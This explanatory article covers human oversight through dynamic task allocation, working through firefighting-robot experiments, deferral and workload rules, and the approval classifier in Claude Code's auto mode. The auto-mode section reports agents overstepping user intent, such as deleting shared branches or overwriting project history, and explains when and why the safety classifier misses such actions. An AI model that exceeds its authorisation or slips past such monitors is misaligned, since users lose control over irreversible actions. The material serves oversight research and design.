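# Human oversight through dynamic task allocation: when people take decisions back from AI systems, and why they often do not

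## What it means to take a decision back from an AI system

Dynamic task allocation divides decisions between a person and an automated system, and the division can change as they work. The system makes some decisions itself and passes others to the person, case by case, and the person can take back any decision the system has kept. Researchers have studied this arrangement in simulations of hospital triage and firefighting, among other settings. It is attractive because the system handles routine decisions while a person still makes, and is accountable for, the most important ones. For this to work, the person has to recognize those important decisions in time.

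*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) describes a simulation, based on the Rotterdam fire brigade's work with its own robot, in which a robot searches a burning office building. The robot finds a critically injured man, and someone has to decide whether firefighters should go in to fetch him. The building will collapse in forty minutes, and the temperature is above the safety threshold. The robot scores the decision's moral sensitivity at about 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 6 and keeps the decision, because it hands over only those that score above 5. A supervisor watching on a screen can still claim it. Six seconds at the screen are a minute in the building, so a supervisor who takes half a minute to read the robot's message has used five of the forty minutes.

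Moral sensitivity here means the degree to which a decision may affect someone's welfare, rights or values. The robot is the agent, a term for any AI system or machine that makes decisions or hands them over. A supervisor who claims the rescue decision performs a self-reallocation. This differs from overruling the robot because it changes who decides, and the supervisor may still choose exactly what the robot would have chosen. A supervisor who receives a decision and gives it to the robot performs an agent-reallocation. Intervention is a broader term that covers both kinds of reallocation and any act that stops the agent or alters what it does.

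### Between approving everything and approving nothing

The simplest alternative is a fixed division of labour, in which the robot always searches and the commander always decides about crews. Everyone knows their job, but the stakes of the same decision can vary greatly from one room to the next. If smoke is spreading slowly and the team knows where the fire started, it hardly matters morally whether they put out the fire before leading a lightly injured person outside. If smoke is spreading fast and the source of the fire is unknown, the choice may determine whether that person lives.

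Other alternatives differ in how much the person has to approve. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, use a common three-way distinction. With a human in the loop, nothing happens without a person's informed approval. The clearest example is remote control, which is how fire services mostly run firefighting robots. The software equivalent is the approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse a single action before the agent carries it out. With the human off the loop, the robot explores the building and makes every decision, including moral ones, without an operator. With a human on the loop, a person watches and intervenes when necessary. Dynamic task allocation belongs in this last category, although some decisions go to the person even if they don't intervene.

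A person can take a decision back from an AI system only if they are really able to intervene. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of a stop button that does not work, which only seems to give the person an option. On their account, an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation to know when and how to use that power, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job. Someone who can only observe lacks the power to change what happens. For high-risk AI, the EU's AI Act requires that the overseer be able to intervene while the system is in use, for instance by stopping it or overriding its output, as the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues.

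Systems also differ in who may change how tasks are divided between person and machine. In an adaptive system, the machine changes the division. For example, a cockpit computer might take over routine checks when the pilot's workload rises. In an adaptable system, the person changes it, as a driver does by switching cruise control on and off. The firefighting robot combines the two, which engineers call mixed-initiative. The robot initially allocates every decision using rules set by its designers, and the supervisor can change the allocation at any moment.

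The supervisor finds out at once if the robot hands over a decision it could safely have kept, because a question is waiting for an answer. But if the robot keeps a decision it should have handed over, the work carries on. The robot sends a message explaining the allocation, but the supervisor does not have to reply. The supervisor therefore has to correct the robot without being asked in exactly the cases where it has misjudged how serious the situation is.

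### From a list of strengths to moral decisions

The idea of dividing work by who does it better goes back at least to air traffic control after the Second World War. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report for the American Air Navigation Development Board, listed people as better at perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines as better at speed, force and repetition. Engineers later took this "Fitts list" as a recipe for a fixed division of labour, though Fitts and his colleagues had cautioned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do.

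The psychologists who wrote the same report also doubted that people were suited to most monitoring tasks, a warning that has held up better than their list. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, expected some readers to dispute the view that men are "extremely poor monitors of machines", and he noted that experiments could settle the question. A safeguard that requires a person to watch a machine and step in at the right moment relies on the ability these psychologists doubted.

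In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about remotely operated undersea vehicles, replaced the two-column list with a scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level the person does the whole job up to the point of execution. People still confuse levels five and six. At level five the computer acts only if the human approves, while at level six it tells the human what it is about to do, in time for the human to stop it. At level ten the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. The scale gave designers a vocabulary for partial automation, but a designer could still choose one level and keep it.

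William Rouse, an American systems engineer, treated the division of tasks between human and computer as something that could change during operation. From the late 1970s he modelled a pilot and a computer as having overlapping responsibilities for a single queue of tasks, so that a task could go to whichever of them had the capacity at that moment. Allocating tasks by workload in this way improved efficiency.

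Researchers have only recently applied dynamic allocation to moral decisions. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020), in *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams*, described several ways of sharing such decisions as "team design patterns", reusable descriptions of who does what in a team and when. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, tried three patterns with experienced ambulance nurses, who had to assign patients to intensive care, a ward or their own homes during a simulated pandemic with too few beds. The paper treats dynamic allocation as a way for people to retake control whenever a task requires moral decisions, provided they understand the machine well enough to recognise its shortcomings. The firefighting version followed in 2024. Its designers listed among its disadvantages that an operator with too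 much or too little to do may miss moral decisions that the robot is making. In practice, though, AI agents in high-stakes work are often still tools under direct human control, as Verhagen (2026) observes in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*.

The purpose of reallocation changed when its basis moved from workload to morality. Giving a task to the wrong party wastes some time under Rouse's test, but under the moral test it may mean that no person made a decision about someone's life. The two tests can also conflict, since the gravest decisions in a fire may well come up when the supervisor is busiest, and a rule based on workload would then give them to the machine.

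### Tracking and tracing

These designs aim for meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a machine might commit a war crime for which nobody could be held responsible. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, which most later work has adopted.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that people have in the circumstances. If danger to a fire crew is a reason to hold the crew back, then greater danger should affect what the system does. Tracing requires at least one person who designed the system or works with it to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to recognise their own moral responsibility for it. If the people who built a robot did not understand it and its supervisor did not recognise any responsibility for the outcome,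 the robot would fail the tracing condition even if it met the tracking condition.

Taking a decision back bears on both tracking and tracing. When the robot scores the rescue too low and keeps the decision, the supervisor can bring the relevant moral reasons back into play by claiming it. The person and the robot together can then pass the tracking test, which the robot alone would fail. The conduct can be traced back to the supervisor only if they understood what the robot was doing. Van der Waa and colleagues draw on a NATO research group's definition of meaningful control, which requires an informed choice made in sufficient time to influence the system. Under this definition, a supervisor who understands the problem too late to influence the system lacks meaningful control, even though they are informed.

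Philosophers disagree about what tracking can establish. Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that it cannot identify who is responsible. If a crew would probably die, the supervisor, the designer and a passer-by all have the same reason not to send it in. A robot that responds to that reason is therefore not responding to any one of them in particular. If he is right, responsibility depends on tracing alone, and the measures chosen for the 2024 firefighting paper are closer to that view. Tracking can still be a requirement for how the robot behaves, because people in the building have an interest in a robot that responds to danger, whoever is answerable for it.

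### Four outcomes when the agent keeps a decision

Verhagen and colleagues used a scheme from signal detection theory to test whether supervisors take back the right decisions. Psychologists developed the theory to study how well observers pick out a signal from noise. The scheme sorts each decision the agent keeps by whether it should have gone to the supervisor and whether the supervisor takes it back.

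| | The decision should be the person's | The agent may rightly keep it |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor claims it** | Justified intervention (hit) | Needless intervention (false alarm) |
| **Supervisor leaves it** | Missed intervention (miss) | Justified restraint (correct rejection) |

These labels are based on who decides, regardless of the outcome. If the robot keeps the rescue decision, sends the crew in and everyone survives, the supervisor's failure to step in still counts as a miss. The labels also depend on a standard for which decisions a person should make, and someone has to choose that standard because it can't be measured. The 2025 experiment used a sensitivity score of 4.2, the point at which people in a survey stopped being comfortable with a machine deciding. A different standard would reclassify some misses as justified restraint.

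A low number of interventions isn't enough to show that an agent is allocating decisions well. Suppose four supervisors each watch a robot keep fifty decisions.

- **Hit.** Forty-nine of the decisions are routine and one is the rescue in the overheated building. The supervisor claims that one. The intervention rate is 2 per cent and the supervision was perfect.
- **False alarm.** The decisions are the same fifty, but this supervisor claims a routine one, about a small fire in a room with little smoke, and lets the rescue go. The rate is again 2 per cent, and the only decision that mattered went unclaimed.
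- **Miss.** Ten of the fifty are rescues in a building close to collapse. The supervisor is busy on the radio and claims none. The rate is zero.
- **Correct rejection.** All fifty are routine. The supervisor reads every message, agrees each time that the robot may decide, and claims none. The rate is zero here too, and a log of button presses could not tell this supervisor from the one on the radio.

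The arithmetic behind this is short. Let *b* be the base rate, here the share of kept decisions that should have been the person's. Let *H* be the hit rate, the share of those that the person claims, and *F* the share of the remaining decisions that the person claims needlessly. Then

intervention rate = *b* × *H* + (1 − *b*) × *F*.

The intervention rate alone cannot determine the base rate, the hit rate and how often people take decisions back needlessly. Even if they never do so needlessly, an intervention rate of 2 per cent could result from a base rate of 2 per cent and a hit rate of 100 per cent, or from a base rate of 40 per cent and a hit rate of 5 per cent.

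A small study on an earlier version of the firefighting simulation has this difficulty. In a bachelor's thesis, *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, Wu (2024) gave twenty students the robot's ordinary explanations and another twenty an additional account of what would have changed the robot's allocation. Students given the ordinary explanations intervened in 6 per cent of the robot's decisions on average, compared with 1.6 per cent for those given the additional account, a difference that could easily be chance. Wu reads the lower figure as possible evidence of better understanding and agreement. But the students in that group also reported more trust in the robot's abilities, and too much trust would lower the figure in the same way. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations without a count of the decisions the students should have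 taken back.

Verhagen and colleagues use two ratios. The hit rate, hits divided by hits plus misses, is the share of decisions needing a person that got one. The true discovery rate, hits divided by hits plus false alarms, is the share of interventions that were necessary. When they presented the scheme to five experts on meaningful human control, two said that only the hit rate really mattered, because a supervisor who steps in needlessly has at least stayed aware and kept responsibility. The group also warned against reading much into single cases. A person in full control can still make a bad decision, and a good result can occur with nobody in control, so control can be judged fairly only over a series of situations.

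The experts' indifference to false alarms is hard to accept in full. A supervisor who takes back every decision has a perfect hit rate but is approving everything again, which is the workload the arrangement was meant to remove. Taking back a decision needlessly also leaves the supervisor less attention for what the robot does next, and all five experts agreed that misses caused by overload are a sign that control is lacking. The evaluation method that Verhagen and colleagues later proposed counts both the hit rate and the false alarm rate towards a supervisor's performance.

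## How a system chooses which decisions to keep and which to hand over

Each time a decision comes up, the firefighting robot describes the situation using a few features, such as the temperature and the number of victims, and computes a score from them. It compares the score with its allocation threshold and announces who will decide. The supervisor then has some time to change the allocation before the robot acts. Other systems score different things, such as how confident the agent is or how busy the person is, but most also compare a number with a threshold.

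A mistake in the first step affects all the later ones. The robot detects victims and fire only when it is right next to them, and it updates its estimate of how fast the smoke is spreading only when it comes across fire or smoke. Its score can therefore be based on outdated information about the building, and the supervisor is the only safeguard against that.

Pandeva's bachelor's thesis, *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (2024), gives the wording of the announcements in a related version of the simulation. When the robot keeps a decision, it tells the supervisor that the predicted moral sensitivity is below its threshold and that they can reallocate the decision to themselves. When it hands one over, it asks the supervisor to decide and adds, "Take as much time as you need." The announcements of kept decisions omit that sentence, which is understandable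 because the robot is about to act. But supervisors therefore get explicit permission to take their time only on decisions the robot has already rated as morally sensitive.

Making sense of these messages takes time, which Verhagen and colleagues list among the disadvantages of the design.

### Scoring moral sensitivity

The robot's scores come from a survey. Expert firefighters first named the features they considered most important for each of four kinds of decision. Verhagen and colleagues then described two versions of each decision to 54 people, who rated its moral sensitivity from 0 to 6 and explained what would have to change for them to rate it very differently. The researchers used the resulting 1,153 data points to fit one linear regression for each kind of decision. They dropped the duration of the fire because it did not significantly predict the ratings.

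In the equations below, *M* is the predicted moral sensitivity, *R* is the minutes until the building collapses and *V* is the number of victims. A description in parentheses counts as 1 if true and 0 if false.

| Decision | Predicted moral sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Keep searching for victims, or switch to fighting the fire | *M* = 0.37 + 3.74 (number of victims unknown) + 4.63 (one victim) + 4.65 (several victims) + 0.002*R* + 0.39 (fire source unknown) |
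| Put out the fire first, or evacuate first | *M* = 2.20 + 0.31*V* − 0.41 (smoke spreading at normal speed) − 2.22 (smoke spreading slowly) + 1.73 (fire source unknown) |
| Send in firefighters to find the fire source | *M* = 3.58 + 2.27 (unclear whether anyone is inside) + 3.76 (one victim) + 3.26 (several victims) − 0.020*R* − 0.61 (temperature above the safety threshold) − 1.48 (temperature below it) |
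| Send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim | *M* = 6.47 − 0.050*R* − 1.91 (temperature below the safety threshold) − 0.48 (victim close to the fire source) |

For one lightly injured person, the second equation gives a score of 2.20 + 0.31 − 2.22 = 0.29 with slow smoke and a known fire source, and 2.20 + 0.31 + 1.73 = 4.24 with fast smoke and an unknown source.

Some coefficients are odd. One victim raises the sensitivity score for sending in a crew to find the fire source by more than several victims do. A temperature above the safety threshold lowers that score, perhaps because respondents saw less of a dilemma when the building was obviously too dangerous to enter. The equations predict how people rate situations, and those ratings need not follow a consistent principle.

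The treatment of missing information matters more in practice. In the first equation, an unknown number of victims adds less to the score than one known victim. The score is always above 5.0 if at least one person is known to be inside, but it cannot exceed 4.8 if nobody knows how many people are inside. A robot with a threshold of 5.0 would therefore consult its supervisor when there is a known victim and decide alone when the number is unknown. Many supervisors would presumably want to be asked in both cases.

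The survey also supports some parts of the equations better than others. Fifty-four people rating eight descriptions gives only 432 ratings, so most of the data points presumably came from the follow-up answers about what would change a rating. Both versions of the rescue decision described a building thirty minutes from collapse, so the effect of *R* in the rescue equation must come from those follow-up answers. Because the equation is linear, a cool building 150 minutes from collapse scores −2.94 on a scale that starts at 0. This doesn't change the allocation, since the robot would keep that decision anyway. Verhagen and colleagues were studying how people respond to the robot, and for that they needed equations that were reasonable and easy to interpret.

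### Three rescues under two thresholds

Take a rescue in which the temperature is above the safety threshold and the victim is far from the fire source. The last two terms of the rescue equation are then zero, and the score depends only on the time left:

- With 60 minutes left, *M* = 6.47 − 0.050 × 60 = 3.47.
- With 45 minutes left, *M* = 6.47 − 0.050 × 45 = 4.22.
- With 25 minutes left, *M* = 6.47 − 0.050 × 25 = 5.22.

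Verhagen and colleagues built two robots that differ only in the score above which they hand over a decision. The threshold is 3.5 for the cautious robot and 5.0 for the more autonomous one. The researchers treated 4.2 as appropriate.

| Minutes until collapse | Score | Cautious robot (3.5) | More autonomous robot (5.0) | Who should decide, by the 4.2 standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.47 | Keeps | Keeps | Robot |
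| 45 | 4.22 | Hands over | Keeps | Supervisor |
| 25 | 5.22 | Hands over | Hands over | Supervisor |

The first row is only a calculation, because in the simulation the temperature does not pass the safety threshold until 50 minutes are left.

In this kind of rescue, the two robots act differently between about 45 minutes left, when the score passes 4.2, and about 29 minutes left, when it passes 5.0. This period lasts 16 minutes in the building, or roughly a minute and a half at the supervisor's screen. During it, the cautious robot asks the supervisor to decide. The more autonomous robot announces that it will decide, and the supervisor makes the decision only by stepping in unprompted. Participants in the experiment did so for about 27 per cent of the decisions in this score range.

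The exact boundary is somewhat arbitrary. With 46 minutes left, the score is 4.17 and a supervisor is correct to leave the decision to the robot. A minute later, leaving it to the robot counts as a missed intervention, although hardly anything morally important has changed.

### Where the figure of 4.2 comes from

The survey also asked people how comfortable they would feel if the robot made each decision, from −3 for extremely uncomfortable to +3 for extremely comfortable. Comfort fell as moral sensitivity rose, and the fitted line crossed zero at a moral sensitivity of 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues chose 3.5 and 5.0 because they are about equally far from 4.2 and are easy numbers to work with.

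A line through everyone's answers hides how much people differ. Some respondents were probably uneasy well below 4.2, and others comfortable well above it. Their comfort also doesn't measure the robot's competence, since people may feel uneasy about a robot that would decide well or happy with one that would decide badly.

Verhagen and colleagues argue that a threshold based on people's comfort is at least better than an arbitrary one. They also expect that a different value would have changed their results little, since they used 4.2 only to judge whether supervisors had intervened correctly. That may be true of the experiment, but in a real fire service, whoever set the threshold would decide which rescues the robot asks a person about. The average comfort of 54 survey respondents seems a weak basis for that decision.

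### Handing over when the agent is unsure

A moral sensitivity score takes no account of whether the robot is likely to decide well. An older rule looks at nothing else. C. K. Chow, an engineer working on machines that read printed characters, showed in 1957 and 1970 when such a machine should refuse to classify a character and leave it to a person. Suppose a mistake costs 1 and handing over costs *d*. If the machine's best guess has probability *p* of being right, keeping the case has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The machine should therefore hand over when

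1 − *p* > *d*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *d*.

If handing over a character is rated a tenth as bad as making a mistake (*d* = 0.1), the machine hands over every character it is less than 90 per cent sure of. Lowering *d* means fewer mistakes and more work for the person.

Chow's rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. In a simple extension, the agent multiplies the chance of a mistake by the harm it would do, *L*, and hands over the decision when (1 − *p*) × *L* > *d*. With *d* at 0.1, an agent that is 99 per cent sure keeps a decision where *L* is 1, because the expected harm is 0.01. It hands over one where *L* is 100, because the expected harm is 1. Unlike the firefighting robot, this agent combines confidence and stakes.

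Chow's rule also ignores whether the person would do any better. A blurred X-ray may defeat the radiologist as well as the software, in which case handing it over achieves nothing. Research on "learning to defer", a term introduced by David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel in 2018, trains a system on the person's past decisions as well as the correct answers. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag worked out in 2020 how to train such a system so that it approaches the best possible rule. If *h* is the probability that the person would get this particular case right, and *c* is the cost of asking, the system hands over when

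*h* − *c* > *p*.

A system that is 70 per cent sure of its answer keeps the case if the person would be right only 60 per cent of the time. It hands the case over if the person would be right 95 per cent of the time, unless asking would take a great deal of time or money. In 2025 Yannis Montreuil and colleagues extended this approach so that a system can send one case to several experts at once.

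These rules work best when someone can later establish the right answer. That is usually possible for a tumour on an X-ray, but it may never become clear whether a commander was right to hold a crew back, so *p* and *h* are hard even to define for a moral decision. Van der Waa and colleagues make the more modest suggestion that the agent report how often it behaved correctly in similar past situations. Somebody still has to judge what correct behaviour was and which situations are similar enough to count.

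Confidence rules fail when an agent is confidently wrong. If a model misreads a scan with 98 per cent confidence, it keeps the case under any sensible value of *d*. Learning to defer helps if the training data contain similar mistakes, since the system can then learn that the person does better on such scans, but it can't help much with kinds of mistake that are missing from those data.

One alternative to training on correct answers is to learn from how earlier allocations turned out. Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues (2026), in *HAAS*, built a system of this kind for software engineering and manufacturing and tested it in simulation. They argue that nobody has a list of the best allocations to train on in advance. Their system first scores how well a task suits AI:

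AI affinity = *w*₁ × repetitiveness + *w*₂ × technical depth + *w*₃ × (1 − creativity) + *w*₄ × (1 − ambiguity) + *w*₅ × (1 − human interaction).

Each feature runs from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, a task scoring 0.9 for repetitiveness, 0.5 for technical depth, 0.1 for creativity, 0.1 for ambiguity and 0 for human interaction has an affinity of 0.84. The system then chooses among five ways of working, from a person working alone to full AI autonomy, with three shared arrangements in between. It learns from the results which one to use.

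None of the five features measures how much harm a mistake could do. A separate set of rules accounts for that, and can limit the AI's autonomy or require a person to check the work. The system applies these rules before it learns anything, so it can't learn to break a safety rule for better results. But the protection depends on someone having marked the right tasks as safety-critical.

### Handing over when the person has time

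Rules based on workload look at the person instead of the decision. In its simplest form, such a rule hands over a decision only if

current workload + workload of the new decision ≤ the most the person can handle.

Workload is difficult to measure. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* (Dehais, Lafont and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds of measures, based on people's performance, their self-reports, and signals from the body or brain. Different measures can conflict for the same person, so a system that relies on one may hand over a decision it would have kept if it had relied on another.

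A better rule would set a minimum workload for the person as well as a maximum. People do worse when they have too much or too little to do, and their minds can wander when they only have to watch. A rule that spares them as much work as possible could therefore make them less likely to notice a decision they need to take back.

Dehais and colleagues also question whether attention is simply a limited supply. If it were, people with more mental capacity should be better at noticing unexpected events, but studies have found no such correlation. Someone fixed on one goal can miss an alarm despite having the capacity to deal with it. A system might therefore correctly detect that a person has spare capacity and still send a message that the person doesn't take in.

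Pelechano and colleagues train their system to treat allocations that tire people out as worse. In their manufacturing simulations, stricter rules about human involvement sometimes both improved performance and reduced fatigue. This suggests that more human involvement need not wear people out, though the workers were simulated. No level of strictness was best in every setting.

A workload rule can leave the most serious decisions to the machine, so workload is more useful for deciding when to ask a person about a minor matter, or which of several people to ask. In 2024 Jean Alves and colleagues added workload limits to learning to defer, so that a fraud detection system could stay within the number of cases each analyst could review.

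### Stopping risky or irreversible actions

Software agents often use a rule based on what an action could do. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user to approve each command or change to a file before it goes ahead. In auto mode, a second AI model takes over most of these approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes an action can take:

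1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching its text, go ahead at once. So do actions covered by a specific permission that the user has already given. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python code, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
2. Changes to files inside the project also go ahead, since the user can review them later in the version history.
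3. Everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, which is the second AI model.

On the second route, a record of changes serves much the same purpose as the firefighting robot's waiting period, because a user who can find and undo a bad edit doesn't have to catch it before it happens. Sending a crew into a burning building can't be undone in this way.

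The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, the second stage reasons through the same material more carefully and makes the final decision. There are more than twenty rules about what to block, covering such things as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, weakening security and interfering with systems that other people use. In outline, the classifier blocks an action if

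the action is dangerous, and the user has not authorised it.

The classifier interprets authorisation narrowly. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode would block this. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secret data to an outside service, even if the user has authorised them. A user who wants one carried out has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

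When the classifier blocks an action in Claude Code, the agent receives the reason and normally looks for a safer way to do the task itself, though it may also ask the user for permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running without a user interface, the program stops instead.

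The error rates of the two stages show how much depends on where a system sets its threshold for blocking an action. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. Adding the second stage reduced needless blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent, or roughly one more dangerous action in ten. Because the test included only 52 dangerous actions, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

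In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a user's request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic acknowledges that a miss rate of 17 per cent would be worse than careful human review, though in a later test the classifier caught far more than human reviewers did.

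The return to manual approval does not fix these misses, because Claude Code counts only the actions that the classifier blocks. But the limits are good at catching an agent that repeatedly tries something the classifier recognises as dangerous. At a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty blocks by mistake, so a session that reaches the limit probably contains something worth checking.

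Better information can reduce misses without changing the threshold. For example, uploading code may be routine if the project is private but a leak if it is public. Anthropic's classifier now checks where the code is going before it decides. After changes of this kind, its miss rate on attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

### Errors that come without a warning

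The other rules share the firefighting robot's weakness. If the system wrongly judges a situation to be safe or easy, it goes ahead without asking. A confidence rule hands over only the cases the agent rates as difficult, and auto mode blocks only actions the classifier labels dangerous and unauthorised. A workload rule has a similar problem if the system classes a distracted person as available.

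Suppose the robot finds a victim far from the fire source with 25 minutes left, and the temperature is above the safety threshold. The correct score is 5.22, so both robots should hand over the decision. But if a faulty sensor shows a temperature below the threshold, the score drops by 1.91 to 3.31, and even the cautious robot keeps the decision. The supervisor sees a message with a low score and a reassuring temperature. To catch the mistake, they would need a reason to doubt the reading, such as a report from the crew outside.

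A separate checker helps somewhat. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification cannot sway it. Anthropic found that adding those explanations and the results of earlier commands made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped. But the classifier is itself a Claude model and may share some of the agent's blind spots. It also cannot tell whether the agent looked up or invented the name of a job it is trying to cancel.

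Lowering the threshold leaves room for error. If 4.2 is the right standard, the cautious robot can underestimate a decision's sensitivity by almost 0.7 and still hand over everything that should go to a person. In the rescue equation, overestimating the time to collapse by 14 minutes lowers the score by 0.7. The more autonomous robot has no such margin, and keeps decisions scoring between 4.2 and 5.0 even when its scores are accurate.

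Caution adds to the supervisor's work. In the experiment, the cautious robot handed over about 71 per cent of decisions, compared with about 19 per cent for the more autonomous one. The cautious robot's supervisor therefore had to make roughly 52 more decisions in every hundred, including some below 4.2 that the robot could have kept by the researchers' own standard.

Let *q* be the share of all decisions that should be the person's but that the agent keeps, and let *H* again be the hit rate. Then

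missed decisions as a share of all decisions = *q* × (1 − *H*).

Lowering the threshold reduces *q*, but it may also reduce *H*, because a supervisor who is answering one question has less attention for the decisions the robot keeps in the meantime. Verhagen gives an invented example of a supervisor who fully understands the robot and their own responsibility but is too overloaded to intervene, and so scores zero for overall control. If the hit rate fell from 60 to 20 per cent, the lower threshold would have to halve *q* just to keep the number of missed decisions the same.

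A lower threshold also does little about large errors. To hand over the rescue with the faulty temperature reading, the robot would need a threshold below 3.31. It would then hand over every rescue of this kind from 63 minutes before collapse, but would still keep the decision if the error were slightly larger.

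## How often people take decisions back: the firefighting experiment

The central result of the 2025 experiment by Verhagen and colleagues is that supervisors of the more autonomous firefighting robot took back only 26.99 per cent of the decisions that should have been theirs by the 4.2 standard. This seems to count against a safeguard that depends on people stepping in, although some supervisors may have left decisions to the robot because they thought it should make them.

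### Two robots and three kinds of explanation

Seventy-two people each carried out two rescue tasks, one with the cautious robot and one with the more autonomous one. The researchers varied which robot and which building came first, and swapped the robots' names, Brutus and Titus. None of this made a significant difference to the results.

Each building had fourteen offices, and the supervisor and robot had at most fifteen minutes to get the victims out. Some decisions had visible harmful effects. Falling iron sometimes blocked the exit if the robot put out a fire before evacuating someone, and the fire sometimes spread if it evacuated the person first. The published statistics imply about 1,900 decisions in total, or roughly thirteen per task.

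All participants saw a description of the situation, the two options, the robot's allocation and the moral sensitivity score. A third of them saw only this. Another third also saw a chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the score. The chart used a method called SHAP, which starts from a baseline, usually the average score, and divides the difference between the baseline and the actual score among the features. For example, if the baseline were 3.6 and a rescue scored 4.5, the chart might attribute 0.6 of the difference to the time left and 0.3 to the temperature.

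The last third saw a chart of the potential good and bad consequences of both options. For a rescue, these might include saving the victim and injuring the crew. The researchers wrote the consequences by hand before the experiment and made the two charts look as similar as possible, so that any difference in people's behaviour would come from the content.

The simulation paused twice during each task so that participants could answer questions about the building and the robot. They filled in surveys after each task, and the researchers interviewed 22 of them at the end. Verhagen and colleagues registered eight predictions in advance. The results confirmed two, partly confirmed two and did not confirm four.

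### Decisions left to the robot

The figure of 26.99 per cent covers decisions scoring from 4.2 to 5.0, which only the more autonomous robot kept.

People's rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29.70 percentage points, which is larger than the average. This is only weak evidence of a split between vigilant and passive supervisors, because each person saw about four of these decisions, judging by the published counts. With so few, a single extra intervention would raise someone's rate by 25 points. If everyone had the same 27 per cent chance of claiming each decision, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 22 points. The average is more reliable, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way.

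It is harder to say how many of the unclaimed decisions were really missed. The 4.2 standard reflects only the participants' average comfort. A participant who was comfortable up to 4.8 would deliberately leave a decision scoring 4.5 to the robot, and the researchers would count this as a missed intervention. Suppose half the participants were comfortable up to 4.8 and never claimed such decisions, while the other half accepted the 4.2 standard and claimed 54 per cent of them. The average would still be 27 per cent, but half the participants would have done what they thought was right.

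The interviews give this reading some support. Participants mostly said they had not intervened because they trusted the robots and found them competent, predictable and ethical, which are reasons to leave a decision alone. But people who overlooked a decision could hardly have reported overlooking it, and those who trusted the robots may have trusted them too much.

Disagreement with the standard is unlikely to explain everything, because the people who saw potential consequences took back more decisions than the others. The researchers had balanced the three groups for gender, age, attitude to risk, trust in technology and utilitarian views, so there is little reason to think that this group started out with a stricter standard. A different chart should not have mattered much if the other participants had left decisions to the robot out of firm conviction. If the researchers had asked each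 participant beforehand which decisions a robot may make, they could have counted misses against that person's own standard.

Verhagen and colleagues report that people who saw the consequences took decisions back notably more often from about 4.2 upwards. This is some evidence that 4.2 is a reasonable standard, but the other two groups showed no such rise.

### Agreement, trust and preference

The cautious robot did better on most of the measures that compared the two.

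| Measure | Cautious robot | More autonomous robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions handed to the supervisor | 70.62% | 18.58% | Due to the thresholds |
| Agreement rate (average rank) | 87.3 | 57.7 | Significant (*p* < 0.0001) |
| Stated agreement (average rank) | 80.4 | 64.6 | Significant (*p* < 0.01) |
| Moral trust (0 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.44 | Significant (*p* < 0.005) |
| Capacity trust (0 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.65 | Not significant (*p* = 0.34) |
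| Control score | 50.58% | 46.90% | Significant (*p* < 0.05) |

The average ranks come from ordering all 144 results, two per person, from lowest to highest. If the results did not differ between the robots, both averages would be around 72.5.

The agreement rate measures how often supervisors accepted the robot's choice of who should decide:

agreement rate = allocations the supervisor left unchanged ÷ all allocations by the robot.

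A supervisor who changed two of thirteen allocations would have an agreement rate of 11 ÷ 13, or 85 per cent. Stated agreement comes from two survey questions about whether participants agreed with most of the allocations and felt comfortable with them.

Verhagen and colleagues conclude from the lower agreement with the more autonomous robot that people prefer more involvement to greater robot autonomy. But the agreement rate could fall without any such preference. The more autonomous robot keeps far more decisions, so its supervisor has far more to take back. Suppose supervisors take back 15 per cent of the decisions that either robot keeps, and give back 5 per cent of those it hands over. They would change

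- 0.294 × 15 + 0.706 × 5 = 7.9 per cent of the cautious robot's allocations, and
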